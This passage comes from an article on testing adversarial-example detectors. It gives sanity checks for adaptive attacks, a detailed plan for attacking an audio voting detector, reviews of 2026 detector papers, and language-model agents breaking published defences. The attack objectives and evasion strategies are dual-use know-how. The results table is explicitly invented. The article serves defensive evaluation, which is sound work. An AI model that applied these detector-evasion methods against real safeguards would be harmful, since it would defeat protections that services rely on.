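The last sign is the easiest to check. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a panda with a real picture of a gibbon, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate would let about 95% of such pictures through. If an unlimited attack succeeds much less often than that, its search has failed. WaveGuard's test passes this check, since Mel inversion and LPC both failed once the noise was loud enough.

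Even a finite budget can be too large for a detector's reported success to be believable. Tramèr cites an MNIST detector that reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks within an L2 distance of 8.9, while flagging up to 20% of benign digits. But the average digit is less than 8.9 away from a digit of another class. An attacker could substitute that other digit, and there would be nothing to distinguish it from a benign input.

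Testers should also be suspicious when a crude attack beats a thorough one. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that reads a classifier's inner layers and can be moved to a new classifier. The paper tests it against four informed attacks, all with a limit of 8 brightness levels. The detector's AUC was 0.836 against a single-step attack, 0.874 against one with 20 steps and 0.912 against one with 100 steps. More steps should have helped the attacker and lowered the AUC.

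The pattern may come from the attack's objective, which adds the classifier's error to a term for evading the detector, with equal and fixed weights. Because the classifier's error has no upper limit, a long search can keep raising it on images that are already misclassified without getting better at evading the detector, the problem Bryniarski and colleagues describe. Failed attacks could also explain the pattern. The classifier still labelled 9% of attacked images correctly, averaged over the four attacks. If nearly all of those came from the single-step attack, about a third of that attack's images failed to fool the classifier. The detector might score such images as clean, which would lower the AUC even though the classifier labelled them correctly. Measuring how often each attack both fools the classifier and evades the detector would show which explanation is right.

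### A test plan for a voting detector

A telephone menu, for example, might recognise ten words, silence and unknown speech. Its detector makes six copies of each clip, using MP3, AAC, Opus, Speex, Mel inversion and LPC, and measures the L1 distance between the recogniser's probabilities for each copy and those for the original. It flags the clip if at least two of the six distances exceed a threshold t, so the second-largest distance is effectively the score. The tester can then set t for almost any false positive rate, whereas counting changed labels would allow only a handful of rates.

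The tester first writes down what the attacker wants and knows. Here the attacker sends sound files directly to the service and wants the recogniser to output one particular word out of the ten. In the main test, the attacker has the recogniser, the exact settings of all six transformations, the voting rule and t. Tests with two weaker attackers help to interpret the result. One doesn't know about the detector, and the other knows its design but has to train their own recogniser.

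A noise limit of 255 steps per sample would match the genetic attack on the original six-transformation detector. The tester should also run the attack at limits of 64, 128, 500, 1,000 and 4,000 steps and with no limit, because plotting the results shows how much noise an attack needs to evade the detector and lets readers choose their own limit. Decibel figures didn't settle whether people could hear the noise that beat WaveGuard, so a group of listeners should judge some of the successful clips.

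The tester then sets t so that the detector flags 1% of benign clips, and checks this rate on clips from other speakers. With 10,000 independent clips, the measured rate will be accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.

The informed attacker looks for the noise δ, within the limit, that makes

ℓ(x + δ) + Σ wᵢ ℓ(gᵢ(x + δ))

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the six transformations gᵢ and the weights wᵢ set their importance. For a clip z with raw scores Z and a target word τ,

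ℓ(z) = max(0, κ + max Zⱼ(z) − Z_τ(z)),

where the inner maximum covers all classes j except τ. This term reaches zero once the target word leads by κ, so the search moves on to the copies that still disagree. With twelve classes and κ = 8, a copy at zero gives τ a probability of at least 99.6%. Two such copies can't differ by more than 0.01 in L1 distance, which should be well below t.

The voting rule also helps the attacker, because one copy can disagree without the input being flagged. The tester should therefore run seven versions of the attack, one with all six transformations and six that each leave one out. For the codecs, the attack can ignore the compression when it computes the gradient, as attacks on JPEG do. Ignoring the transformation failed against LPC in WaveGuard's test, so the attack needs versions of LPC and Mel inversion that provide a usable gradient.

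Before trusting the result, the tester works through some checks:

1. Attack the recogniser without the detector. If this doesn't succeed nearly every time, the rest of the test means little.
2. Attack each transformed copy on its own. If one of them resists, find out whether its gradient is at fault.
3. Remove the limit on the noise. The attack should then get through about as often as a genuine recording of the target word.
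4. Double the number of steps and random starting points until the success rate stops rising.
5. Run a genetic search on the same objective. If it does better than the gradient attack, the gradients are misleading.
6. Build clips against simpler versions of the detector, without its most awkward transformations, and try them on the full one.

Comparing the detector with a few baselines shows whether the six transformations are worth using. One baseline should be Speex alone, because it did almost as well as the vote in the 2018 results. The tester should also attack a rule that flags clips when the recogniser is unsure, and a recogniser trained on adversarial clips with no detector. Each baseline needs an attack designed for it, with the same budget and effort.

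The final report might look like this, with invented results for 1,000 clips at 255 steps and a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | Misread as the target word | Of those, flagged | Recall | Misread and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, static | 870 | 800 | 92% | 70 |
| Gradient steps, static | 1,000 | 450 | 45% | 550 |
| Gradient steps, informed | 900 | 90 | 10% | 810 |
| Genetic, informed | 600 | 180 | 30% | 420 |
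| Any of the four | – | – | – | 840 |

The headline recall is 84%, with a margin of about 2 points. If the designers had run only the first attack, they could truthfully have reported 92%. They should also publish the detector, the attack code and the successful clips, so that others can look for attacks they missed.

### What detector papers did in 2026

Several recent papers run attacks aimed at the detector. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier learns from images made to fool both networks. The detector flags an image if the verifier gives the classifier's chosen label too low a probability.

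Each informed attack targeted a particular wrong label, and the tests included only images that the classifier gave that label. At a false positive rate of 5%, the verifier caught 39% to 47% of them when the attack could change each value by up to 8 brightness levels. Four simpler detectors, each tested against an attack on its own score, caught between 0% and 2.4%. Nearly all the benefit came from training on informed attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far omitted that step in their CIFAR-10 test, the share of attacks that got past the detector rose from 54% to 99.8%.

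These claims are modest enough to be believable. By Tramèr's conversion, the CIFAR-10 result implies a classifier with about 30% accuracy against pixel changes of up to 4 brightness levels, far below the 79% that the best real classifier had reached by 2021. The attack aimed for one given label each time, so an attacker who accepted any of the nine wrong labels could do better.

With an L2 limit of 3.0, recall at the same false positive rate was 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN, but 62% on STL-10, another collection of photographs. Some of this may come from the size of the limits rather than the type of distance. On an image 32 pixels square, changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of only 1.7, so the L2 limit allowed much larger changes. STL-10 images are originally 96 pixels square. If the test kept that size, the same change gives a distance of 5.2, so the L2 limit allowed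 smaller changes.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a whole batch of inputs differs from a reference set of clean images. The detector compares the two sets by how widely the classifier's internal features spread and by how much those features change when random noise is added. The table shows how often each measure raised the alarm on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of 5% per batch.

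| Measure | 10 images, static | 10 images, informed | 50 images, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| Both combined (USAD) | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The measure that worked better against static attackers worked worse against informed ones, so static results alone would have led to the wrong choice. Larger batches help the defender, but an informed attacker can hide a few adversarial images among clean ones. When a fifth of a 50-image batch was adversarial, USAD raised the alarm only 35% of the time, even against a static attack. It would be harder to detect an attacker who both adapted to the detector and mixed in clean images.

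Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, report no attack aimed at their detector. The detector combines a network trained to recognise types of attack with a check of how the classifier's answer changes under JPEG compression, blurring and other alterations. The network has a precision of 93.4%, a recall of 89.6% and a false positive rate of 3.8%. The final test set had five adversarial images for every clean one, and at that ratio the recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 99%. The reported precision may be lower because it counts an attack assigned to the wrong type as an error, or because it comes from a different set.

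Boughdiri and colleagues describe their attacker as "white-box", with complete access to the target model, but that model is the classifier, not the detector. Their "zero-day" test combines a gradient attack with rotation and scaling, which lowered AUC from about 92% to 86.5%. The combination was new to the detector but wasn't designed to evade it. Readers can't tell from either label whether an attack targeted the detector, so they need to check what the attacker was optimising.

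SAEgis, the detector for vision-language models that uses internal features, also has no published test of this kind. Three of these five detectors therefore have published tests against informed attackers. Of those three, only USAD's results allow a direct comparison of static and informed attacks on the same detector. GraphRectify's main results are AUCs, with no recall at a fixed false positive rate.

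The 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists three kinds of defence against adversarial inputs that have proved resilient, and detection is not among them. The three are training on adversarial examples, randomised smoothing (which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input) and formal verification.

### Letting AI agents run the attack

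Building a separate attack for each detector takes expert time, which is one reason so many papers stop at static tests. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. They gave the models the code of published defences and asked for adversarial examples that defeat them. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the research defences.

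Those results are from early 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so the results are little evidence of what agents can do now. If an agent breaks a detector, the result is conclusive because anyone can check the examples. If it fails, its attack needs the same checks as a human's, and a designer could too easily take the failure as proof that the detector is robust.

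### What static tests are still good for

Static tests are useful because many attackers won't know about the detector or won't bother to adapt to it. Static attackers include people who play a downloaded recording near a phone or run an old attack tool unchanged. For a service that mostly faces such attackers, static recall is the relevant figure, provided the test used the attacks they are likely to use.

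A static test with a strong attack is also an easy way to reject a detector. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector that fails against a strong attacker who doesn't know about it will also fail against attackers who do. Their test with the CW attack was enough to show that Metzen's detector fails, before they designed an attack specifically for it.

Detectors can make an attack harder without stopping it, as MagNet and Mel inversion did. An attacker who can't see the detector may also need many more attempts, and a service can count them. How much this deters attackers depends on what they stand to gain, which laboratory tests don't measure.

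The protection can disappear quickly, because once one person works out the informed attack and publishes a tool or a finished recording, people who know nothing about the detector can use it. A service that relies on static recall should therefore keep collecting the inputs that get past the detector, and measure recall again whenever a new attack appears.
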